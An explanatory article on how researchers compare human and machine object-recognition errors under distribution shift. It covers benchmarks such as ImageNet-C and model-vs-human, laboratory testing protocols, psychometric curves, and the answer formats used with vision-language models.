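# Comparing human and machine errors under distribution shift

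## What does it mean for people and models to fail alike?

Object recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. For some years, machine-learning models have done this about as accurately as people when the pictures are clear photographs of everyday things. Both people and models make more mistakes when the photographs are blurred, noisy or low in contrast. Researchers who compare human and machine errors under distribution shift study how similar these mistakes are. They examine whether people and models get the same pictures wrong, and whether a model that mislabels a blurred cat gives it the same label a person would.

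Most of the evidence comes from experiments with images, although researchers have asked the same question about speech and text. An observer is the person or program that gives the answers in such an experiment.

### Distribution shift

A model learns from a training set of examples, and its makers then measure it on a test set that they held back. If both sets come from the same source, the test is weak evidence of how well the model will do on data from elsewhere. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines a distribution shift as a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution, where a distribution is the pattern of which inputs occur and how often. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives "dataset shift" and "domain shift" as other names for it. Such shifts are common, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025)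 lists medical images from another hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent as examples.

Inputs that depart from the training distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, say researchers use the term ambiguously and separate four meanings. Some authors apply it to an input whose true class is missing from the model's list, so the model cannot answer correctly. Researchers who compare models with people use it more narrowly, for pictures that still show a cat or a truck but differ from the training pictures in their visual properties.

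Some shifts are made artificially, by altering ordinary photographs with a program. ImageNet-C, a much-used test from 2019, applies 15 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur and snow, at five strengths each (*LaF*, 2022). Each kind is a distortion type, its strength is the severity, and one type at one severity is a condition. Severity is a program setting and can be a poor guide to how hard the picture has become. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered the pictures in a multiple-choice test and averaged the results of nine recent models. The weakest setting of glass blur, which smears a picture as frosted glass would, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest setting of darkening lowered it by 1.6.

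Other shifts arise without a program. Ecologists leave automatic cameras in the wild and use models to identify the animals in the photographs, and a camera in a new place brings new vegetation, light and angles. In Koh and colleagues' version of this task, models had a macro F1 score of 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) sought such a shift by having crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, viewpoint and background chosen at random. Networks from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that they had learned from.

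A lower score on new inputs may reflect their difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely than in others, and crowded heads are hard to pick out however a model is trained. To separate the two effects, one can train a second model with some photographs from the new regions mixed in, then test both models on those regions. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the shift itself lowered the score by about 14 points.

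### Three families of model

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small learned filters across the picture and combines the results layer by layer, from edges and textures up to larger parts. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. Both usually assign the picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from pictures together with text, and the name covers two different kinds of model. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is of the first kind and matches pictures to captions. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), CLIP turns the picture and each candidate label into lists of numbers, then returns the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. One version classifies 68% of ImageNet correctly this way, with no labelled training examples for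 the task. The second kind, a multimodal chat model, takes a picture and a written question and produces a written reply, from which the experimenter still has to extract an answer. Saxena and colleagues tested chat models, but most of the VLMs in comparisons with people are of the first kind, and a result for one kind need not hold for the other. VLMs also overlap with CNNs and ViTs, since the part of CLIP that processes the picture can be either.

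### A training set on one side only

The gap that Barbu and colleagues found has since shrunk. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives results for five image encoders that choose among labels much as CLIP does. They score between 80.4 and 84.3% on ImageNet and between 73.0 and 82.2% on ObjectNet, and each loses between 1.6 and 7.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different lists of classes. Models may now cope better with shift, or they may face less of it, because they learned from enormous collections of web pictures that may well include chairs lying on their sides.

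There is good evidence for the second explanation in the case of drawings and paintings, which CLIP recognizes far better than older networks did. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP and found that at least 7.9% were drawings, paintings or other renditions. That is about 16 million, or twelve times as many images as all of ImageNet contains. When CLIP was trained only on natural photographs, it performed noticeably worse on renditions.

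A test set of sketches is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained on ImageNet, but much less so for CLIP. People still call such test sets OOD whichever model they are testing. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) points out that the usual tests with sketches and renditions take ImageNet as their reference point. So does model-vs-human, a benchmark of 17 sets of altered images with human responses, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) released in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. For a model, though, one can in principle check whether a test set is OOD by inspecting the model's training set.

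We cannot determine whether an image is out of distribution for a person. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have no finite, controlled training distribution and learn over a lifetime from whatever they come across. An adult has seen fog, cartoons and the view through a wet windscreen, but there is no record of that experience to check a blurred photograph against, and any such record would differ from person to person. The remedy from the wheat fields doesn't help either, because nobody can raise a second copy of the same person on blurred pictures to find out how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the detail that blur removes.

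Most studies have avoided the difficulty by using the model's definition, under which a picture is OOD if it departs from ImageNet, and showing people the same pictures. Xu and colleagues' OOD score instead grades a distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. This score measures difficulty, so "OOD for people" means harder for people than a clear photograph, whatever the reason.

### Ten pictures, seven right

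The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs an observer gets right. It has to be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing at random from a fixed list of answers. With the 16 categories in model-vs-human, the chance level is 1 in 16, or about 6%.

Suppose a person and a model each name the objects in ten blurred photographs, all of different objects, and each gets seven right. Both have an accuracy of 70%, far above chance. Three cases could produce these scores.

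| Case | The person misses | The model misses | Wrong labels | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, truck, boat | cat, truck, boat | the same | 10 of 10 pictures |
| 2 | cat, truck, boat | dog, chair, clock | no shared miss to compare | 4 of 10 pictures |
| 3 | cat, truck, boat | cat, truck, boat | different | 10 of 10 pictures |

In case 1, the person and the model both call the cat a dog, the truck a car and the boat an airplane. In case 2, the person makes the same three errors, but the model labels those pictures correctly and mislabels three others that the person gets right. In case 3, both mislabel the cat, the truck and the boat, but the person answers dog, car and airplane, while the model answers bottle, oven and knife.

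Accuracy is 70% in every case, so it doesn't distinguish the cases. Failing alike therefore has two parts, getting the same inputs wrong and giving the same wrong answers to them. The pair in case 3 get the same inputs wrong but give different wrong answers.

Two observers can miss the same pictures by chance. If each missed three of the ten pictures at random, they would share at least one miss about seven times in ten, and would miss the same three once in 120 tries. High accuracy also forces agreement. Geirhos and colleagues note that two observers who are each right on 95% of pictures must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never miss the same picture. Researchers therefore use error consistency, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the accuracies alone. The agreement forced by high accuracy is also one reason to test on distorted pictures, which produce enough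 errors to compare.

For the second part, the usual record is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Each cell counts how often that answer was given for that category. The matrix would reveal case 3, because the model's table has an entry for a cat labelled "bottle" and the person's has none. But it doesn't record which picture each answer was for. Suppose a test contains six photographs of cats, and the person mistakes the first three for dogs while the model mistakes the last three for dogs. If their answers otherwise match, their confusion matrices are identical, even though they never got the same cat wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) criticizes earlier comparisons for using confusion matrices, which lose crucial information by pooling single trials (one answer to one picture).

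### Why anyone asks, and what a match would prove

Cognitive scientists care whether people and models fail alike because they use neural networks as working models of human vision. A network that recognises objects might explain how people do it, but equal accuracy is only weak evidence that it does. Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models of 2021 equalled or beat people on most of the datasets in model-vs-human, where people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, but that the models and people made errors on different pictures. The networks therefore did not closely reproduce the way people recognise objects.

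Engineers have a more practical reason. People who work with a model need to anticipate when it will go wrong, and they start by judging from their own eyesight. Someone who did so would probably worry about very dark photographs and trust slightly smeared ones, but the nine models of Saxena and colleagues had more trouble with the smeared ones. Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable and that people will more readily accept its failures. But similar errors do not necessarily make the person and the model safer together. A person who checks a model's answers catches the mistakes they would not have made themselves, so they would catch few from a model whose errors were exactly human.

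Even a perfect match in errors would not establish that two observers work in the same way, which matters for the scientific purpose. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two standard sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort. They take different steps but always return the same sorted list, so their output cannot distinguish them. Similar errors are thus "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies, and the evidence is stronger when it goes against similarity. If two observers agree on what is hard no more than expected by chance, they are not using the same strategy.

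Even the necessary condition should not require a perfect match, since two people do not err on exactly the same pictures either. Their attention lapses, and they tire towards the end of a long session. A model can therefore fall well short of a perfect match with one person and still come as close as a second person would. For this reason, agreement among people on the same pictures is the standard for judging agreement between models and people.

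## How are people and models put through the same test?

Agreement among people can serve as a standard for models only if both are shown the same pictures and choose from the same answers. Many comparisons follow a protocol that researchers at the University of Tübingen have used since 2018. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues describe it in detail in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They ran twelve experiments, each altering photographs in a different way, and collected 82,880 trials from people.

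### One trial in the laboratory

The observer sits in a dark room, 123 cm from a monitor, with their chin on a rest. A small square appears in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms). A photograph replaces it for 200 ms, and then a patch of random noise, the mask, covers the same place for another 200 ms. Sixteen icons follow, and the observer has 1,500 ms to click on the one that fits the photograph. The next trial then begins whether or not they have clicked, so every trial lasts 2.2 seconds.

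A square draws the observer's gaze to the spot where the photograph will appear. A chin rest fixes the observer's distance from the screen, so the photograph, which is about 6 cm wide, keeps a constant apparent size. Fine noise is harder to see from farther away, so an observer who leaned back would be taking an easier test.

Experiments show people each picture only briefly to bring their task closer to the network's. A standard network passes information through its layers once, from the picture to the answer, which is called feedforward processing. The brain also has many connections that run the other way, through which later stages of vision can influence earlier ones. People can reliably name the object in an ordinary photograph after less than 200 ms, without moving their eyes, and researchers often attribute this rapid recognition mainly to feedforward processing.

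Without a mask, the visual system would keep processing the photograph after it left the screen, in effect giving the observer more than 200 ms. The mask interrupts this processing with noise that has a 1/f spectrum, in which coarse variations between light and dark are strong and fine ones are weak, much as in natural photographs. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that such a mask reduces feedback in the brain as much as a behavioural experiment can.

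The 16 icons stand for five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). These are entry-level categories, the names that first come to mind. Most people who see a German shepherd say "dog", and few could tell apart the more than 100 dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Observers name all the icons aloud before they start, so a later wrong click is unlikely to come from a misread icon.

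The test is a forced choice, so observers have to guess when they are unsure. If they could decline to answer, a cautious person would score differently from a bold one who had seen just as much. A trial counts as an error if the observer doesn't click before the deadline. Networks always answer, so this rule puts people at a slight disadvantage, as observers missed the deadline on only 1.91% of trials.

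Between three and six people took part in each experiment. Most experiments had 1,280 trials and took about 47 minutes, excluding breaks. With eight severities and 16 categories, each person saw ten photographs per category at each severity, or 160 photographs per severity. If someone's true accuracy at one severity is 64%, a score from 160 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so each person's curve is reasonably precise. The small number of people is a weaker point of the design.

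No observer saw the same photograph twice, because a second look would be easier than the first. Each category came up equally often, so nobody could gain by favouring one icon. In 2018 every observer had their own random selection of photographs, so that an unlucky draw wouldn't affect everyone. Separate selections don't suit a picture-by-picture comparison, and in *Beyond accuracy* Geirhos and colleagues require all observers to judge the same pictures.

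They also recommend showing each person the pictures in a different random order, because people tire. If everyone saw the same order, they would tend to make mistakes on the same late pictures, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that those pictures were harder. A network gives the same answer to a picture wherever it comes in the sequence.

Small technical differences can matter too. In the earlier experiments of 2018, people saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. Geirhos and colleagues later used the smaller size for both. They had also saved the early pictures as JPEGs, which discard some detail. When three observers repeated the contrast experiment with pictures in a lossless format, their accuracy rose by an average of 2.68 percentage points.

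### From 1,000 probabilities to 16 answers

An ImageNet network produces 1,000 probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. To turn them into one of the 16 answers, the researchers use WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. The probability for "German shepherd" therefore counts towards "dog". The researchers ignore classes outside the 16 categories, such as those for fruit. They then combine the probabilities within each category, and the category with the highest result is the network's answer.

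A network's probabilities for the classes within a category can be summed or averaged. Geirhos and colleagues summed them in 2018, but *Beyond accuracy* later used the average, as does model-vs-human. Suppose a network receives a badly blurred photograph and spreads a probability of 0.30 evenly over 100 breeds of dog, while giving 0.10 to each of two kinds of elephant. Summing gives 0.30 for dogs and 0.20 for elephants, so the answer is "dog". Averaging gives 0.003 for dogs and 0.10 for elephants, so the answer is "elephant".

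Averaging is the better rule for this test because the 16 categories occur equally often in it. By Bayes' rule, the probability a network assigns to a class depends on how well the picture fits the class and how common the class was in training. ImageNet's classes are roughly equally common, but more than a hundred of them are dogs, so the network's starting probability is far higher for a dog than for an elephant. The correction is to give each category a starting probability of 1/16 and divide it equally among the category's classes. Each class in a category of n classes then has a weight proportional to 1/n, so adding up the weighted probabilities is equivalent to averaging the original ones.

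The choice matters most for heavily distorted pictures, where no class clearly scores highest. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of a picture's light and dark components. Both categories contain many ImageNet classes, so summing over classes may have contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same network answered "bottle" to almost everything under strong uniform noise.

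A researcher could avoid the conversion by training a new final layer with 16 outputs, but would then have to choose training data and settings, and each choice could change the errors under study. Without retraining, at least the same fixed rule applies to every ImageNet network.

### The psychometric function

With several severities of a distortion, an observer has several accuracies. The psychometric function is a curve through them, and it makes observers comparable even if nobody tested them at exactly the same severities. Its usual form is

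accuracy at x = guess rate + (1 − guess rate − lapse rate) × F(x)

Here x is the strength of the signal, such as a photograph's contrast, and F(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. If x is the strength of a distortion, the curve falls instead, but its parts are the same.

The guess rate is the accuracy expected by chance, 1/16 in the Tübingen protocol. The lapse rate is the error rate that remains when the picture is clear, because the observer blinked or clicked the wrong icon. Accuracy therefore ranges from the guess rate to 1 minus the lapse rate.

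A common choice for F is the Weibull function, F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), where α is the scale parameter and β sets how abruptly the curve rises. At x = α, the exponent is −1 for any β, so F is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. With a guess rate of 1/16 and a lapse rate of 0.02, accuracy at that point is 0.0625 + 0.9175 × 0.632, or about 64%.

The threshold is the signal strength at which F reaches an agreed value, often one half, though with a Weibull function many researchers use α. A lower threshold means the observer needs less signal. The slope is the steepness of the curve at the threshold. Suppose two observers have the same threshold, with α at a contrast of 10%. The first, with β = 2, has an accuracy of 27% at half that contrast and 96% at twice that contrast. The second, with β = 4, has an accuracy of 12% at the lower contrast and 98% at the higher one. The second observer goes from mostly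 failing to almost always succeeding over a narrower range of contrasts.

Because the guess rate is a separate term, thresholds from different tasks are easier to compare than raw accuracies. An observer with an F of 0.632 scores 64% with 16 possible answers and about 80% with two, despite seeing equally well in both tests. The lapse rate accounts for occasional slips on very clear pictures. If it is set to zero, even one such slip is nearly impossible under the formula, and the whole curve has to be flattened to fit it.

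### Asking chat models what they can see

Researchers have begun to fit such curves to the answers of multimodal chat models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the oldest measurements in vision research, contrast sensitivity. It is measured with patterns of light and dark bands at different spatial frequencies, which are counted in cycles (one light and one dark band) per degree of visual angle. For each frequency, the experimenter lowers the contrast until the observer can no longer see the pattern. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at that threshold. In people, it is highest at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree and falls off for coarser and finer patterns.

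Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested eight open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They showed the models patches of noise that contained a narrow range of frequencies, at 160 contrasts between 0 and 0.8, and asked a question such as "Is there a pattern in the image?". They used 25 wordings of the question and ten noise patches for each combination of wording, frequency and contrast. They then fitted a Weibull function to the share of "yes" answers and took the contrast at 50% "yes" as the threshold.

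All eight sensitivity curves correlated positively with the human one, from 0.31 for Qwen2.5VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5VL-3B. But correlation captures only the shape of a curve, and no model matched people in both shape and absolute sensitivity. Qwen2.5VL-3B, despite having the most human-like shape, tied for the largest distance from the human curve in absolute sensitivity, with a root mean square error of 131.6. LLaVA-1.5 came closest in absolute terms, with an error of 109.8, but its correlation was only 0.54.

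The wording of the question changed the results. InternVL2.5 models often switched between "yes" and "no" when only the phrasing changed, while LLaVA-1.5 was steadier. Some of the wordings differ in meaning, since a person might well say that a patch contains "noise" but no "design". Even so, a threshold measured with a single prompt would be weak evidence of what such a model can detect.

A more basic difficulty is that the task is yes/no. A model biased toward "yes" reaches 50% at a lower contrast than an equally sensitive model biased toward "no", so the threshold reflects both sensitivity and response bias. The fitted formula can't separate the two because it has no guess rate, which amounts to assuming that nobody ever reports a pattern at zero contrast. A forced choice, such as showing two patches and asking which contains the pattern, would largely avoid this. The frequency scale is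 also a matter of convention, because a model has no viewing distance. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree, as on a typical modern display, and a different value would shift the model curves sideways relative to the human one.

Some evidence suggests that the curves still measure something real. The researchers altered ordinary photographs at one range of frequencies at a time, either by adding noise or by filtering information out, and kept the total amount of change constant. The two models with reported results, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, both lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they had been most sensitive in the first test. That would be surprising if the first test had measured only a habit of saying "yes".

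### Ducks that turn into rabbits

The same kind of curve works even when there is no correct answer. In a drawing that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow published in 1899, the same lines can be a duck's head or a rabbit's. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made a graded series of such pictures with an image generator, which turns a text prompt into a list of numbers and makes a picture from it. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70% rabbit. They also used six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. They made ten pictures for each combination, 300 in total.

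Twenty people took the test, and the researchers excluded one for unrealistic responses. The other 19 each saw every picture once for 500 ms, in random order, and chose "duck" or "rabbit" after each one. The main measure is the point of subjective equality, the mixture at which an observer gives each answer half the time. Its distance from an even mixture is the observer's bias. Since neither answer is wrong, the curve fitted to the responses has no guess rate, and a single parameter keeps it slightly above 0 and below 1.

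The machine observers were eight ImageNet classifiers, seven CNNs and a ViT. ImageNet has no class called "duck", so Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of two classes, drake and red-breasted merganser, and compared the result with the average for three classes of rabbit and hare. They then drew each answer at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the more probable animal, so a classifier that gave "rabbit" 60% of the probability had a 60% chance of answering "rabbit". They ran 19 rounds of these draws to simulate 19 participants per classifier.

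People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" close to the middle, at mixtures of 47 to 49% rabbit depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers switched earlier, at 36 to 46%, and at every guidance scale all eight switched further from the middle than people did. In a second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, people again had less bias than the classifiers.

People and classifiers put the boundary in different places for identical pictures. This difference matters more than how far either boundary is from the even mixture, which is halfway only in the generator's own numbers. Part of the gap may come from the answer format. ImageNet has no class for a duck that is neither a drake nor a merganser, and this could push classifiers towards "rabbit" whatever they detect in the picture. The classifiers' biases were smaller with elephants, which would fit this explanation because ImageNet has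 classes for both the African and the Indian species.

Most classifiers also had steeper curves than people. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the slope was 6.4 for people and between 7.1 and 8.5 for the classifiers. These figures need caution because Hu and colleagues' 95% interval for people at this setting, 4.4 to 5.9, doesn't contain their own estimate. A classifier's slope also depends on how the experimenter turns probabilities into answers. If each classifier had always chosen the more probable animal, as in the Tübingen protocol, its curve would probably have been even steeper.

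### Performance and competence

The trouble with the ducks is one case of a general problem that the psychologist Chaz Firestone described in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does on a particular occasion, under constraints that may have nothing to do with its capacities. Someone who knows a language still stumbles over words when tired. Firestone argues that researchers often treat a difference in performance between people and machines as a difference in competence, and he calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which both work under equivalent constraints.

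Both people and models can fail a test because of performance rather than competence. A person who recognised a truck but clicked too late has failed on performance, and so has a classifier that detects a duck but has no class for it. The distinction can also become an excuse, since researchers can blame any failure on some feature of the test. To prevent this, they can change the suspected feature and test again. If the difference between people and models disappears, it was probably superficial. If it survives several such changes, performance becomes a less plausible explanation.

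*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers isolate the property they want to compare and align the experimental conditions for humans and models. It also advises them to distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, to test whether a supposed mechanism generalises beyond the original task, and not to assume that a machine solves a problem as people do.

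One case study by Funke and colleagues shows how much it can matter to test people and models under matching conditions. Earlier researchers had searched for the smallest crops of photographs that people could still recognise. When the crops were made slightly smaller or blurrier, human recognition dropped sharply, but model recognition did not. However, the crops had been selected by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used a network to search for the crops instead, the network's recognition also dropped sharply, and they no longer found the reported difference between people and machines.

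The Tübingen protocol does well on alignment, since people and networks see the same kind of picture and choose from the same 16 answers. It is less neutral on the last point of the checklist, because the 16 categories are human ones. A network that learned to separate breeds of dog has to answer in broader categories that it wasn't trained to use. The protocol can be defended on the grounds that using the network's 1,000 classes would be worse, since people can't answer in that many, and that the WordNet conversion at least derives the 16 answers from the network's own output.

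Another imbalance favours the networks. The photographs in the 2018 experiments came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted originals. This makes scores on clear pictures hard to compare, but it can't explain why people did better than the networks on most of the distortions.

Some differences between people and models remain under any protocol. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of spotting pedestrians. An algorithm can repeat the task without tiring and has only the skill it was trained for, whereas a human driver can't set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians look and behave.

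### How long should people be allowed to look?

The time limit is the part of the protocol that most obviously restricts people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied it in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used computer models of 51 kinds of object to render 147 pictures without backgrounds, 51 of upright objects and 96 of objects in odd rotations. Each picture came with two labels, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so chance accuracy was 50%.

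Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and twelve others saw it for 150 ms, and a mask followed each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture on average. Five large vision networks, a mix of CNNs and ViTs, chose from the same labels as the people.

| Observer | Viewing time | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
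| People | 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People | 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People | no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks (mean) | – | 99.6% | 67.1% |

People recognised upright objects as well with 150 ms to look as with unlimited time. When the objects were rotated, people who had only 40 ms did about as well as the networks, and people with unlimited time were almost perfect. Whether people are better than these networks at recognising rotated objects therefore depends on how long the experimenter lets them look.

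The way the pictures were chosen explains only part of the gap between machines and people. They were selected using another network, EfficientNet, and 45 of the 96 rotated pictures were included because EfficientNet got them wrong. The five networks shared some of this weakness, averaging 54.2% on the pictures EfficientNet had failed and 80.0% on the rest. Even on the pictures EfficientNet had recognised, the best of the five reached only 82%, while people without a time limit were nearly perfect.

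The comparison between 150 ms and unlimited time is also flawed because the trials differed in more than viewing time. In the timed trials, the two labels appeared after the picture had gone. In the untimed trials, they were on the screen from the start, and the observers had already seen each picture briefly. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier flash to have made a negligible difference, because the untimed task is so easy. They don't separate the effect of the labels from that of time, so some of the rise from 88.4 to 98.9% may be due to people knowing what to look for. The rise from 69.8 to 88.4% doesn't have this problem, since the labels came after the picture in both groups.

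Ollikka and colleagues point out that the models which matched people in the 2021 experiments had matched people who saw each image for only 200 ms, as the Tübingen protocol requires. That is a fair qualification, but it doesn't make the limit a mistake. A short limit suits a test of whether a feedforward network resembles the first moments of human vision, whereas a test of what people can recognise that models can't should give people as much time as they need. A headline claim that models have reached human accuracy seems to concern the second aim, so results from brief glances can't support it.

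Even when people saw each picture for only 40 ms, they and the networks tended to fail on different pictures. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People, but not the networks, misidentified a rotated jellyfish. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that in such a short time people perceived only a shape and a colour that would suit a lampshade just as well.

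### The answer format for vision-language models

VLMs raise further questions about fairness, because the experimenter has to decide how they answer. Models like CLIP are fairly simple to test. Ollikka and colleagues gave SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, the picture and the two labels, and counted the label with the higher similarity as its choice. A chat model can reply with anything, so the researchers asked six of them what was in the image, listed the two labels as A and B, and asked for A or B in one or two words. They counted a reply that was neither label as wrong. If a model returned no answer, as Gemini did for a few pictures because of a safety filter, they left the picture out.

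On rotated objects, the 2024 chat models ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was close to the accuracy of people without a time limit. GPT-4o reached 84.8%, and SigLIP 84.0%. With 96 pictures, a model that guessed between the two labels would often score as low as Claude 3 Opus did. Claude 3 Opus scored 92.2% on the upright pictures with the same prompt and scoring, which is evidence against the answer format causing its low score on the rotated ones. The format could still have contributed, since a model might be more likely to stray from the two labels when it is unsure of the object. Publishing the off-list replies as a separate category would settle the matter, much as Geirhos and colleagues show missed clicks in a separate row of the human confusion matrices.

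Observers also differ in when they learn the options. Ollikka and colleagues note that people can reconsider after they see the labels. Someone who couldn't make sense of the rotated stretcher may recognise it once the choice is between "stretcher" and "matchstick". A chat model receives the labels with the picture and could do something similar, whereas an ImageNet network computes its 1,000 probabilities without knowing which two will count. This might help explain why Gemini did so much better than the pure vision networks, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 62.5%, did not.

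No single prompt corresponds exactly to the instructions that a person receives. It is sensible to at least test several wordings, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did with their 25 versions, and to report how much the results vary. The wording may matter less when a model chooses between "cat" and "truck" than when it decides whether a faint texture is a "pattern", but this is a guess until someone varies the prompt in a test of this kind.

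Human participants can also misunderstand the question. The participants in Ollikka and colleagues' study were students in Finland, who read the labels in Finnish. Even with no time limit, they made a few errors on upright objects, and some said afterwards that they had misunderstood a label.

### Laboratory or living room?

Geirhos and colleagues tested people in a laboratory rather than on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, because online experimenters have too little control over how long a picture stays on the screen, how the screen is set, how far away participants sit and whether they are paying attention. Laboratory testing is slow, and a website can reach many more people, but the low rate of missed clicks is one sign that the extra control was worthwhile.

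How much is lost by testing people online depends on the distortion. A photograph at 1% contrast may be invisible on a badly adjusted screen, and blur looks milder on a phone than on a large monitor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, participants judged ducks and rabbits on their own devices, including phones. That is probably acceptable when the pictures are clear and shown for 500 ms. The researchers also discarded answers given in under 150 ms or after more than 5 seconds, which removed less than 3% of any participant's trials. They fitted a separate curve to each person, so one unusual screen could distort only one of the 19 curves. These measures would not fix an online test in which the severity of the distortion depends on the display.

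Laboratory experiments have the opposite weakness, since they test few people, who tend to resemble each other. All the observers in the 2018 experiments were students, none older than 28, and one was an author of the study who took part in most of the experiments. The usual defence, which Hu and colleagues give for their own sample, is that psychophysicists look for patterns within each observer and get their precision from many trials per person. This defence works well for a threshold or a slope, but less well when the spread among people is the standard of comparison, because four or five students can't show how much people in general differ from one another.

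## How can human accuracy grade a distribution shift?

To compare a model's errors on blurred photographs with its errors on faded ones, we have to decide how much blur corresponds to how much fading. We can't match them by their settings, which measure different things. In model-vs-human, a blur of 5 is the width of the filter that smears the picture, and a contrast of 10% is the share of full contrast that remains, so a higher number makes the picture harder to recognize in the first case and easier in the second. For rotation, a higher number doesn't always mean a larger turn from upright, since 270 degrees is only a quarter turn away, while 180 degrees leaves the picture upside down.

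If a model errs like people on blurred pictures but not on low-contrast ones, the reason may be the kind of distortion, or the low-contrast pictures may have been harder. Xu and colleagues designed their OOD score to separate these explanations by putting every distortion on one scale of difficulty for people.

### Pooling, matching by eye and a reference network

The simplest way around the problem is to average over the severities of each distortion. Geirhos and colleagues do this for the overall scores in model-vs-human, after dropping the easiest setting and every condition in which people average less than 20% correct. This leaves five contrast settings, from 50% down to 5%, but only three settings of Eidolon III, a distortion that pushes small details out of place. Each average therefore depends on which settings the experimenters included. Averaging also hides how accuracy changes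 as the distortion gets stronger. A model that is right 90% of the time under mild blur and 10% under strong blur has the same average as one that is right half the time under both.

Some researchers have instead picked settings that look about equally damaging, which relies on their own judgement. Matching settings by rank is no better, because the same rank can affect people differently from one distortion to another. In model-vs-human, blur has eight settings, and so does high-pass filtering, which removes a picture's broad areas of light and dark and leaves its fine edges. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people still do better than chance at the seventh setting of blur, but not at the seventh setting of high-pass filtering.

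Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took a more systematic approach when they introduced ImageNet-C. They divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The corruption error (CE) of a network f on distortion type c is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

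where E(f, c, s) is the share of pictures the network gets wrong at severity s. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists average error rates for AlexNet of 56% on images with altered brightness and 92% on images with impulse noise (random coloured specks). ResNet-50, a later CNN, has corruption errors of 57% and 83%, which are its error rates divided by AlexNet's. Multiplying by AlexNet's rates gives raw error rates of about 32% and 77%. ResNet-50 does far worse with noise than with brightness, but so does AlexNet, and the division removes that part of the difference.

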